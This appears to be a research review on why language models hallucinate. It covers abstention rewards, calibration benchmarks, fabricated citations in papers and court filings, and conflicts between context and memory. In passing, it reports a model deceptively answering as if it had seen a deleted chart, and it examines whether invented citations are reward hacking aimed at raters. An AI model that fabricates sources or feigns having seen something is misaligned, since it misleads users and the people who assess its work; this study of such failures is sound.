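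After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). The confidence reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%), so the model made about as many errors as before. The confidence reward reduces errors only when someone sets a confidence threshold and discards the answers below it.

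The gain shrank on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time, its AUROC was 0.60, and its confidence was still off by 34 points on average. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B, but trained it on mathematics. They tested it on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard competition problems, and counted how often the model either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one at a confidence threshold of 0.5. It did so on 39% of the problems when trained on correctness alone, and on 78% when trained with the confidence reward. With the confidence reward, the model therefore gave wrong answers above the threshold on at most 22% of the problems, whereas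 it would have been wrong on about 60% if it had answered everything. Accuracy did not fall (39.5% against 36.1%).

This is good evidence that abstention can prevent many reasoning errors, at least on problems like those in the training data. But some of these errors presumably occur on problems beyond the model's ability, rather than being slips on problems it could solve.

### Training the model to follow a stated threshold

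Wu and colleagues also tried, unsuccessfully, to train a model directly on open rubrics. They drew a random threshold for each question, stated it in the prompt and scored the answer accordingly. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes scores. The algorithm subtracts the average score for the same question from each response's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. If four responses are wrong and four abstain, a penalty of 3 gives scores of −3 and 0, with an average of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the wrong responses end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1. A penalty of 9 gives an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the results are again −1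 and +1. The size of the penalty makes a difference only when the responses to a question include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

The remedy was to drop the division and gradually shrink the rewards at high thresholds during training, so that the largest penalties did not outweigh the rest. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow the prompt. When the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

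A larger version, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of its targets on the three mathematics benchmarks by an average of at most 0.3 percentage points. On SimpleQA, the shortfall was 36.8 points, barely better than the 37.2 points for a model trained on correctness alone. The trained model abstained more and so made fewer errors, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. The paper's explanation is that SimpleQA errors more often come from missing knowledge, which makes confidence less useful for separating the questions a model can answer from those it can't. The model could answer only about 8% of the questions, an example of the difficulty with obscure facts described above.

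### Did the gains carry over to other kinds of error?

Wei and colleagues trained one of their models only on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, a much smaller drop than on factual questions. Almost half of the improvement came from additional right answers. The model abstained on just 2.7% of the problems, up from 0.7%, so little of the abstention it learned on factual questions carried over to mathematics. Training on mathematics works better, as the results on BeyondAIME show. On another set of competition problems, the training with stated thresholds at first reduced wrong answers while leaving the number of right ones almost unchanged.

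The skill also transferred only partly from mathematics to facts. When Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. The model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, and on at least 40% it gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5 or more.

**Supplied documents.** The error rates of Wei and colleagues' models fell both with and without retrieved documents. *CalibraRL*, which raises the reward for abstaining when the model's other attempts at the same question mostly fail, cut calibration error by an average of 30.8% with retrieved documents. But these results combine cases where the documents lack the answer, so abstaining is correct, with cases where the documents contain the answer and the model still gets it wrong. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that errors are harder to detect when the documents contain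 the answer. Their model had an AUROC of 0.80 on a version of HotpotQA that often lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, but 0.69 when all the relevant paragraphs were included.

Wang and colleagues rewarded a long answer only if another model found that reference material supported every claim in it, which encouraged the trained model to leave out doubtful claims. On questions about a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses without any unsupported claim rose from 47% to 79%, while the average response shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.2. Given the share of claims that were supported, this means unsupported claims fell from about 1.4 to 0.3 per response, and supported claims fell from about 7.1 to 3.9. Refusals counted as fully correct, which inflates the result somewhat.

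Without documents, false or unsupported claims on FactScore, which asks for biographies, fell from about 12 to 2 per response for Qwen3-4B but only from about 16 to 8 for MiMo-7B. Qwen3-4B also gave slightly more correct claims than before, while 73% of the claims MiMo-7B still made were wrong. These tests used 100 prompts each and can't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention, because the training checked claims against sources and so taught the models directly what counted as supported.

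Finding the faulty claim within an answer is harder than detecting that the answer as a whole is wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a version of their model to give a confidence score for each step of a solution. Its AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect work was 0.86 for whole solutions and 0.79 for single steps.

### How often do current models answer wrongly?

All the training studies used small models. The best figures for current frontier models come from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero.

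When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

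The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly right answers. The table compares this rate with two more familiar ones. The table's figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published scores.

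| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| "Hallucination rate" (wrong, as a share of all responses not right) | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is thus 22%, 24% or 69%, depending on the denominator. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but guesses on most of the rest. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

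Earlier in 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, for Grok 4.20. The questions have changed, so the comparison is inexact. The change probably affects this rate less than the main score, because models got most of the discarded questions right and the rate excludes correct answers.

Developers have begun to use similar scoring in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

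### Are the remaining errors a floor?

Defenders of abstention incentives can reply that the frontier results above don't show what the incentives could achieve. If models guess because the main scoreboards reward it, as Kalai and colleagues argue, then the four models that scored below zero at high penalties did so because years of training for accuracy had led them to guess, and a prompt can't be expected to undo that.

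Much of the evidence supports this reply. The consistency check found errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to withhold when told the penalty, so these models had signs of doubt that they could have used but didn't. Training models on stated thresholds failed largely because of a fault in the algorithm. Gemini 4 Carbon's results would give it a positive score even at a penalty of 9, although the questions differ from SimpleQA's and the scores don't show whether Google rewarded abstention in training.

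The training studies used small models, which probably also makes the method look worse than it is. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.84 on SimpleQA without their training, compared with 0.70 for the small model with it. A larger model may have better signs of doubt for the training to work with.

But the training studies did use the kind of scoring that defenders ask for, and many errors remained. Between 28% and 41% of the answers from Wei and colleagues' models were still wrong. A threshold of one half allows that many errors, and raising it to 0.75 in the one setting they tried barely made the answers more reliable. The defenders' reply is strongest for short questions about obscure facts, where Gemini 4 Carbon had an error rate of about 5% when it left roughly a third of the questions unanswered. For tasks involving long answers, supplied documents or reasoning, the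 evidence comes from small models, and the gains depended heavily on training for the specific task.

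## Why do models invent citations in long answers?

References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, which the theory in the first section does not fully explain. The theory predicts hallucinations about facts that appear only once in the training data, but few references should be that rare. Authors and publishers want people to know about their work, so a typical paper appears on its author's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy in the *Nature* article.

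This does not contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that the model may be a poor fit for the task, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. That may well be right, but it explains only why a model lacks the exact title, not why it writes one anyway. The premise is also weaker for obscure works than for famous ones. A paper with three citations may appear in the training data only a handful of times, and a full reference has to combine its title, authors, journal and year correctly.

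### What a long answer changes

When a model abstains on a short question, "I don't know" replaces the whole answer. In a long answer, the model can leave out a claim it is unsure of, and the reader will rarely notice. But when the user asks for sources, a missing citation is easy to notice and looks like a failure to do what the user asked.

A model can easily produce a plausible citation, because references follow a strict format and their parts are common. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision that ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that there is a real case called Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings, but it is unrelated to the invented one. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines,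 researchers warn* reports that fake references in medical papers are similarly plausible, since they match the paper's topic, credit real researchers and have believable years. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that researchers checked were fake, and all 18 fitted its narrow surgical subject.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when an invented reference on the preprint site arXiv named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. One would expect this if models build references from names they have seen often. Invented references also contained more names that matched nobody.

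The more references an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one is fake. If each reference has a 95% chance of being real, and the chances are independent, an answer with ten references contains at least one fake with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. So even a perfectly calibrated model that gives only references it is more than 90% confident in can include fakes.

Models also seem less willing to abstain in long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 open-ended questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained substantially more often than in the long answers. The questions differed too, so length may not be the only reason.

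It is unclear whether accuracy falls towards the end of a single answer. The closest evidence comes from these conversations, in which hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later, so some of the rise probably comes from models repeating their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the questions became narrower.

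Longer answers did not necessarily have a higher error rate per claim. When Fan and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort on legal questions, the number of different references in their sample rose from 734 to 1,073, while the hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. With GPT-5.2, references rose from 647 to 920 and the rate fell from 46% to 26%. Reasoning effort changed along with length, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of length.

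### Does training teach models to invent sources?

Raters often prefer answers that look well supported, and few look up the references. A model trained on such ratings might therefore learn to supply references whether or not they exist. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Zain Naboulsi of the company Sparq tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026). The study used 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each domain, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 about obscure but real ones (with 2 to 49 citations), and 100 about works that do not exist. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

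The main experiment used twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from three model families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a checkpoint from each of three successive post-training stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second uses preferences between answers, and the third produces the finished model.

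Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and one asked for at least two citations. Another said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The last asked for a thorough answer about as long as the one with citations, without mentioning sources. The checkpoints gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi's software looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search then checked any they did not confirm.

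On the obscure works, an estimated 4.8% of answers from base models contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% from finished models. Base models have a low rate because they rarely cite anything, not because they are more careful about sources. One base model cited something in only 5% of its answers, while its finished version did so in 76%.

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt but not the model. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

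| | No added instruction | Asked for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which reduced the difference to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models barely changed, but the fall in base models nearly disappeared because one new checkpoint, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated far more when asked for citations (71.7% of answers, up from 47.8%).

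Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources also increased fabrication in post-trained models, from about 34% to 45%. Asking for citations raised it to 74%, so length explains only part of the effect. The number of citations explains another part, because an answer counted as fabricated if any one of its citations was fake, and post-trained models gave more citations when asked for them.

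The size of these effects depends on a correction. Naboulsi had planned to trust every match that the databases reported, but only 12 of 20 checked by hand were right, so Naboulsi re-examined 6,852 matches. Without this correction, the 47.8 points would be 33.5 and the 28 points would be about 13, but the direction of the results would be the same.

### Possibly, but not proven

Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". One prediction failed. If training rewards invention, fabrication should have risen most steeply on questions about obscure works, where a real reference exists but the model is unlikely to have memorized it. Fabrication rose on all three kinds of question, with no sign of a steeper rise for obscure works. The experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints, but the chance was 83% with fifteen,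 and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Most of the rise had already happened after the first stage of post-training. Reward doesn't easily explain this, because at that stage a model copies example answers and receives no reward for its own. It may learn from the examples that good answers come with references. The prompt experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because post-trained models follow instructions more readily. A model that obeys a request for sources but can't check whether they exist will invent some, even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

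A further experiment shows that a reward that doesn't check whether citations are real could encourage models to invent them. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without telling it which ones were real. It scored the finished model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. The program therefore rewarded quantity, and the realism of the fakes made almost no difference. To test whether such rewards cause fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and compare the resulting models.

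The absolute rates are rough. Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to check the automatic judge. On a deliberately difficult sample, about 78% of the citations the judge flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and it flagged about 78% of all the fabricated ones. The comparisons between prompts are more trustworthy than absolute rates such as 56.7%, though the judge began flagging citations more readily partway through the study. Tests mostly suggested that this change did not distort the comparisons.

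The study included no closed frontier models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### What happens when the prompt permits doubt

The prompt to prefer uncertainty over a wrong citation is a weak incentive to abstain, but the study's counts show a large effect. The share of answers containing any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, and the total number of citations fell by almost half. Base models rarely cite under any prompt, so most of the drop must have come from post-trained models. Naboulsi nevertheless describes the resulting abstention rate as near zero and suggests that this is typical of models of this size.

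The two findings are compatible if the models rarely wrote "I don't know" and instead left the references out. We can't tell from the drop in citations how many of the missing ones were fake, and the models presumably dropped some real ones too.

A stronger incentive would penalize fakes, but a penalty works only if someone detects them. Suppose that a reference that looks good earns 1 point and a fake that the grader catches loses L points. If the grader catches a share q of the fakes, a reference with probability p of being real earns on average

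$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-q) - qL\big] = 1 - (1-p)\,q\,(1+L).$$

With the intended threshold t = L/(1 + L), this is positive when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1-t}{q}.$$

If the grader catches every fake, the model gains from giving a reference only when p > t, as intended. With a penalty of 9, that threshold is 0.9, but it drops to 0.5 if the grader catches only one fake in five. If the grader catches fewer than one in ten, the model gains even from references it is certain are fake. An incentive to abstain therefore depends on reliable checking for citations in a way that it does not for short questions with known answers.

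### Are invented references just guesses?

Invented references often show the same instability as DeepSeek-V3's guesses at a birthday. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models follow-up questions about references they had produced, such as who wrote the work. For invented references, models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent lists of authors. For real ones, they often recalled the authors accurately. Asking the model again can thus expose many fakes without any outside source. (Kalai was a co-author, so the idea that models have some usable doubt about references predates the incentive theory.)

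Naboulsi found a related signal inside a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on the model's internal activity as it processed its own citations distinguished real ones from fabricated ones on new questions, with an AUROC of 0.886. This is higher than most of the published values that Yona and colleagues collected for short factual questions. A probe for question difficulty reached only 0.522, so the signal was not just a measure of difficulty. The signal is also specific to citations, since a probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on them. Finding the signal took thousands of labeled examples.

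On this evidence, many fabricated citations are guessing errors with the same cause as an invented birthday. In a citation, however, the model produces a title or a list of names piece by piece, and each piece can look likely given the ones before it. The model's uncertainty about whether the work exists may show only when someone asks about the work separately. Rewarding abstention can reduce these errors if the training makes the model act on that uncertainty while writing.

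Some fake citations will survive even if models are rewarded for saying "I don't know". For instance, a model may confidently attribute the wrong paper to a famous researcher and give the same answer every time. According to The Decoder, commercial models also do poorly at catching their own reference errors in tests with CiteAudit, an open-source checking tool. This is evidence against the idea that models can reliably identify fake references.

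The short questions in *HalluHard* suggest where the doubt is weakest. Models were more likely to abstain when asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up than about obscure real ones. Their explanation is that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but too little to get the details right. (In *PhantomBench*, by contrast, models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones.)

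### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can also be real and still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited SimpleQA for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The model gave the paper's details correctly, but SimpleQA by design contains only questions whose answers do not change over time.

The automatic judge in *HalluHard* checks for such errors by searching for each cited source and reading its text. It marks a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers on 97% of references and 88% of judgments about content.

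The table shows the results for the research questions, as percentages of claims before and after the models got web search. The last column is the overall rate minus the rate of failed references, which leaves the claims whose reference was sound but did not support them.

| Model | All hallucinated claims | Failed reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 75.3 → 52.6 | 28.1 → 6.4 | 47.2 → 46.2 |
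| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 45.4 → 22.6 |

Web search removed about four fifths of the failed references for both models. Unsupported claims with a sound reference fell by half for Claude and hardly at all for GPT-5.2. This second group shrank less partly because of how claims are counted. When search replaces a fake source with a real one that doesn't support the claim, the claim moves into this group. Even with search, about half of GPT-5.2's claims with a sound reference were not supported by it.

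One practical reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often cited research papers without reading the full text. Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which may be why it did better. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may read sources more thoroughly. Search helped less on legal questions. Claude's overall rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

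Court filings show the same split. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. For many decisions, it gives separate counts of fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented sources. For *Mata v. Avianca*, it lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

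Twelve of the decisions dated 25 April to 7 May 2025 have such counts, which total 23 fabricated authorities, 6 false quotations and 11 misrepresented sources. Fabricated authorities therefore make up a little over half. This sample is tiny, but Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also found that fabricated citations were the most common type.

In *HalluHard*, by contrast, failed references accounted for less than half of the hallucinated claims, even without web search. The most likely reason for the difference is that an opposing lawyer can discover within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented. As UNC Law Library notes, the databases include only instances that someone caught and the court reported.

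Those instances are increasing. Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases by the start of June 2026, about 60% of them from people representing themselves. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October, 1,264 of them from 2026. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that leading professional legal research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

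### How many fake references reach published work?

Two large audits from May 2026 give very different figures for fabricated references. In *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported 4,046 among the 97.1 million references they checked in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, as summarized in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

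The four collections are arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three host preprints, with arXiv mostly covering the physical and computational sciences, bioRxiv biology, and SSRN the social sciences. PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. *The Lancet*'s audit covered only the open-access part of PubMed Central, but this can't account for most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were roughly 12,700 invented references in August 2025, and about 8,100 of these were in PubMed Central, twice as many in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

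Much of the gap comes from what each team checked. Topaz and colleagues examined only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database assigns to each article, and excluded about 28 million others, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). An article that doesn't exist has no such number, so a fake could enter the audit only if it carried a false identifier or another article's, and most fakes probably don't. The team then counted a reference as fabricated only if it passed several filters and appeared in none of four databases. They measured how often the references they flagged were actually fabricated, but not how many fakes they missed.

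Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of references that were invented, without identifying individual fakes. They measured the share whose titles they could not match to any known work. That share had been fairly stable until late 2022, and they counted the increase since then as invented references. Their data ran to August 2025, and they assumed the trend would continue to the end of the year. By August, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

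The *Lancet* figure is therefore a minimum, and probably a very low one. Even in the last quarter of 2025, the audit found only about 1.3 fakes per 10,000 checked references, compared with 27 in the estimate for PubMed Central. That estimate may be too high, because it would count some real references as invented if, for example, authors have begun to cite more sources that the databases don't cover. However, fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, as one would expect if language models caused most of the increase.

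Both audits show that fabricated references are rapidly becoming more common. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the number of papers with such references at language technology conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Most affected papers contain only one or two fakes, which suggests that authors usually take a model's list, in which real and invented references are mixed, and don't check all of it.

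We can't tell from these counts how often models invent references, because authors remove some fakes before publication and many papers contain no references from a model. Zhao and colleagues report that when researchers asked models directly for references in experiments from 2023 to 2025, the models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them, depending on the model and the year.

### What checking references achieves

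Looking up a reference works no matter how confident the model was, so it can catch the confident errors that remain when models are rewarded for saying "I don't know". Few publishers seem to do this systematically. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not audit reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still in the published version.

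A simple lookup also raises many false alarms. When Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large indexes, 4.9% of the references had no match. Many of these were real works whose titles the software misread, or sources such as news articles that academic indexes don't cover. Since only about 0.4% of references on arXiv were invented, a tool that flagged every unmatched title would flag about 12 references for each invented one. Correcting the titles and removing non-academic sources cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, or about four for each invented reference, before a final search in Google Scholar.

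A language model with web search can do some of this extra work. In a hand-checked sample of 50 citations, Naboulsi agreed with the database lookup alone on 46% and with the lookup plus a searching model on 96%. Calling every citation real would have scored 88%, because most of them were real. On the difficult sample mentioned earlier, the combination was right about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for calling everything real.

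Even databases can contain fake sources. After the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented Varghese decision to his ruling as an exhibit, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text and linked its citations, according to UNC Law Library. They removed it within days. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a title as real if several papers cite it, so it would miss a fake that had spread this way.

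Other errors pass a lookup because the cited work exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts false legal citations into five types by how hard they are to verify. They range from impossible volume or page numbers, which software can reject at once, to real cases with invented quotations or misstated holdings. Zhao and colleagues think that real sources cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented titles, and they say that reliable methods for detecting these miscitations are still being developed. A lookup would confirm that the SimpleQA paper exists, but someone would have to read it to notice that SimpleQA avoids time-sensitive questions.

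## Why do models contradict the documents they are given?

When the answer is in the prompt, a model doesn't have to remember it, so supplying documents should prevent many hallucinations. But models also get the documents themselves wrong. Take this invented lease:

> The tenant shall pay rent of £1,200 a month, due on the 20th of each month. After the first year, the landlord may raise the rent to £1,260.

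The lease has no deposit clause. The table shows three errors that a model might make when summarizing it.

| Error | In the lease | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | nothing about a deposit | "The deposit is £1,200." |
| Override by memory | rent due on the 20th | "Rent is due on the 1st." |
| Misreading | the landlord may raise the rent to £1,260 | "The rent rises to £1,260 after a year." |

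The invented deposit is a plausible guess, since many landlords ask for about a month's rent. The wrong due date comes from training. Rent is commonly due on the 1st, and the model followed that pattern instead of the date in the prompt. In the misreading, the figures are right, but the model presents an option as a certainty. It could also merge the two sentences and give £1,260 as the current rent.

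"The lease does not say" is the correct answer to a question about the deposit, so a model loses nothing by abstaining there, but it would be another hallucination in reply to a question about the due date, which the lease states. The model could still leave the date out or say it is unsure, but rewarding abstention encourages this only when the model's confidence is low. Since the model had all the information it needed, it may have no doubt at all.

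The limited evidence on whether models doubt their answers suggests the same thing. Damani and colleagues' model was worse at spotting its own errors when the prompt contained every relevant paragraph.

### When the document has no answer

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested whether models invent a value that is missing from a document. They replaced one value with "REDACTED" in each of 750 synthetic documents about finance, law, medicine, news and technology, then asked 14 models for that value with extended reasoning switched off. For 259 of the documents, they also restored the value and asked again.

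On these 259 documents, the models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing, and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present. They did both in 95.8% of the pairs, so they were not simply refusing to answer.

The results for all 750 documents are less reassuring. The models' average score on them was 0.679, where three quarters of the score came from restraint and one quarter from calibration. Even if calibration contributed nothing, the average rate of restraint can't have been higher than about 90%. The weakest model scored 0.379, so it held back on at most about half of the documents. (The automatic classifier behind these scores tended to understate restraint, so the true rates may be higher.)

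The test is also easy because the word "REDACTED" shows that something is missing, whereas a lease without a deposit clause has no such mark. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a study for the company Kamiwaza AI, came closer to the lease example. Roig filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to generate documents from it. Because the facts came first, software could grade the answers without another model's judgment. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out.

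Roig tested 35 open-weight models. With inputs of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of the questions that had none, and other leading models did so for 5% to 7%. At 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was nearly three times as high. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers more than 10% of the time.

Fewer models can handle the longer inputs, so these figures partly reflect differences between the models tested. An earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), followed individual models as the input grew. Most got worse, including GLM-4.6, whose rate of invention rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2%.

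A model can be good at finding facts and still invent missing ones. In Roig's tests at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 235B got about 89% of all questions right, yet it invented answers to about 23% of the questions that had none. Şenol and colleagues found that a model can also do well on one test of whether it invents answers and poorly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first of the 14 models on questions about things that don't exist but eleventh on the redacted documents, while Nova Pro ranked tenth on the questions and first on the documents. Fourteen models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related, but a developer can't assume that a model trained to say it doesn't know someone's birthday will also notice that a clause is missing from a document.

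### Questions about missing images

In a more extreme test, OpenAI gave models questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with every image deleted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 responded deceptively, as if it had seen the chart, 87% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time.

OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some of these tasks, the user asked about an image that was not there. Rewarding abstention can correct this kind of error. The two models differ in other ways too, and the training closely resembled the test, but such a large drop suggests that the reward worked.

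Later results show that a prompt can easily undo it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, reports how often a model tried to answer without the image. Its table separates prompts that require a strict output format, such as only an integer, from more lenient ones.

| Output format | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of abstaining. A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to report that the image is missing. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than its predecessor on lenient prompts. (The 9% for gpt-5-thinking is not directly comparable, since that test counted deceptive responses rather than attempted answers.)

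Models have since begun improving again on at least one related test, where the task requires an unavailable search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to acknowledge that the tool was unavailable one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When memory overrides the document

Researchers study conflicts between a model's memory and its context by creating them deliberately. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of how models write code, describes the usual procedure. Researchers first ask a question without any document and record the model's answer. They then write a document that contradicts this answer and ask again with the document supplied. The new answer can match the model's memory, the document, or neither. In the lease example, they would ask when rent is due, get "the 1st", and then ask again with the clause that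 says the 20th.

In the simplest version of this test, models nearly always follow the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models did so 96% of the time when the contradicting text was fluent. In its own experiments, four of the five models followed the document 97% to 100% of the time when their confidence in their original answer was low, and 94% to 99% of the time when it was high.

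These experiments use a single document written to contradict one fact. Real documents are messier, and some features make a model more likely to override them. If researchers swap one name for another and the text becomes incoherent, it looks implausible and models rely on it less. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to follow a document on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted whether a model would follow the document better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem because people often supply documents when something has changed. For example, a model may have learned last year's regulation from thousands of web pages and then receive this year's version once, in the prompt.

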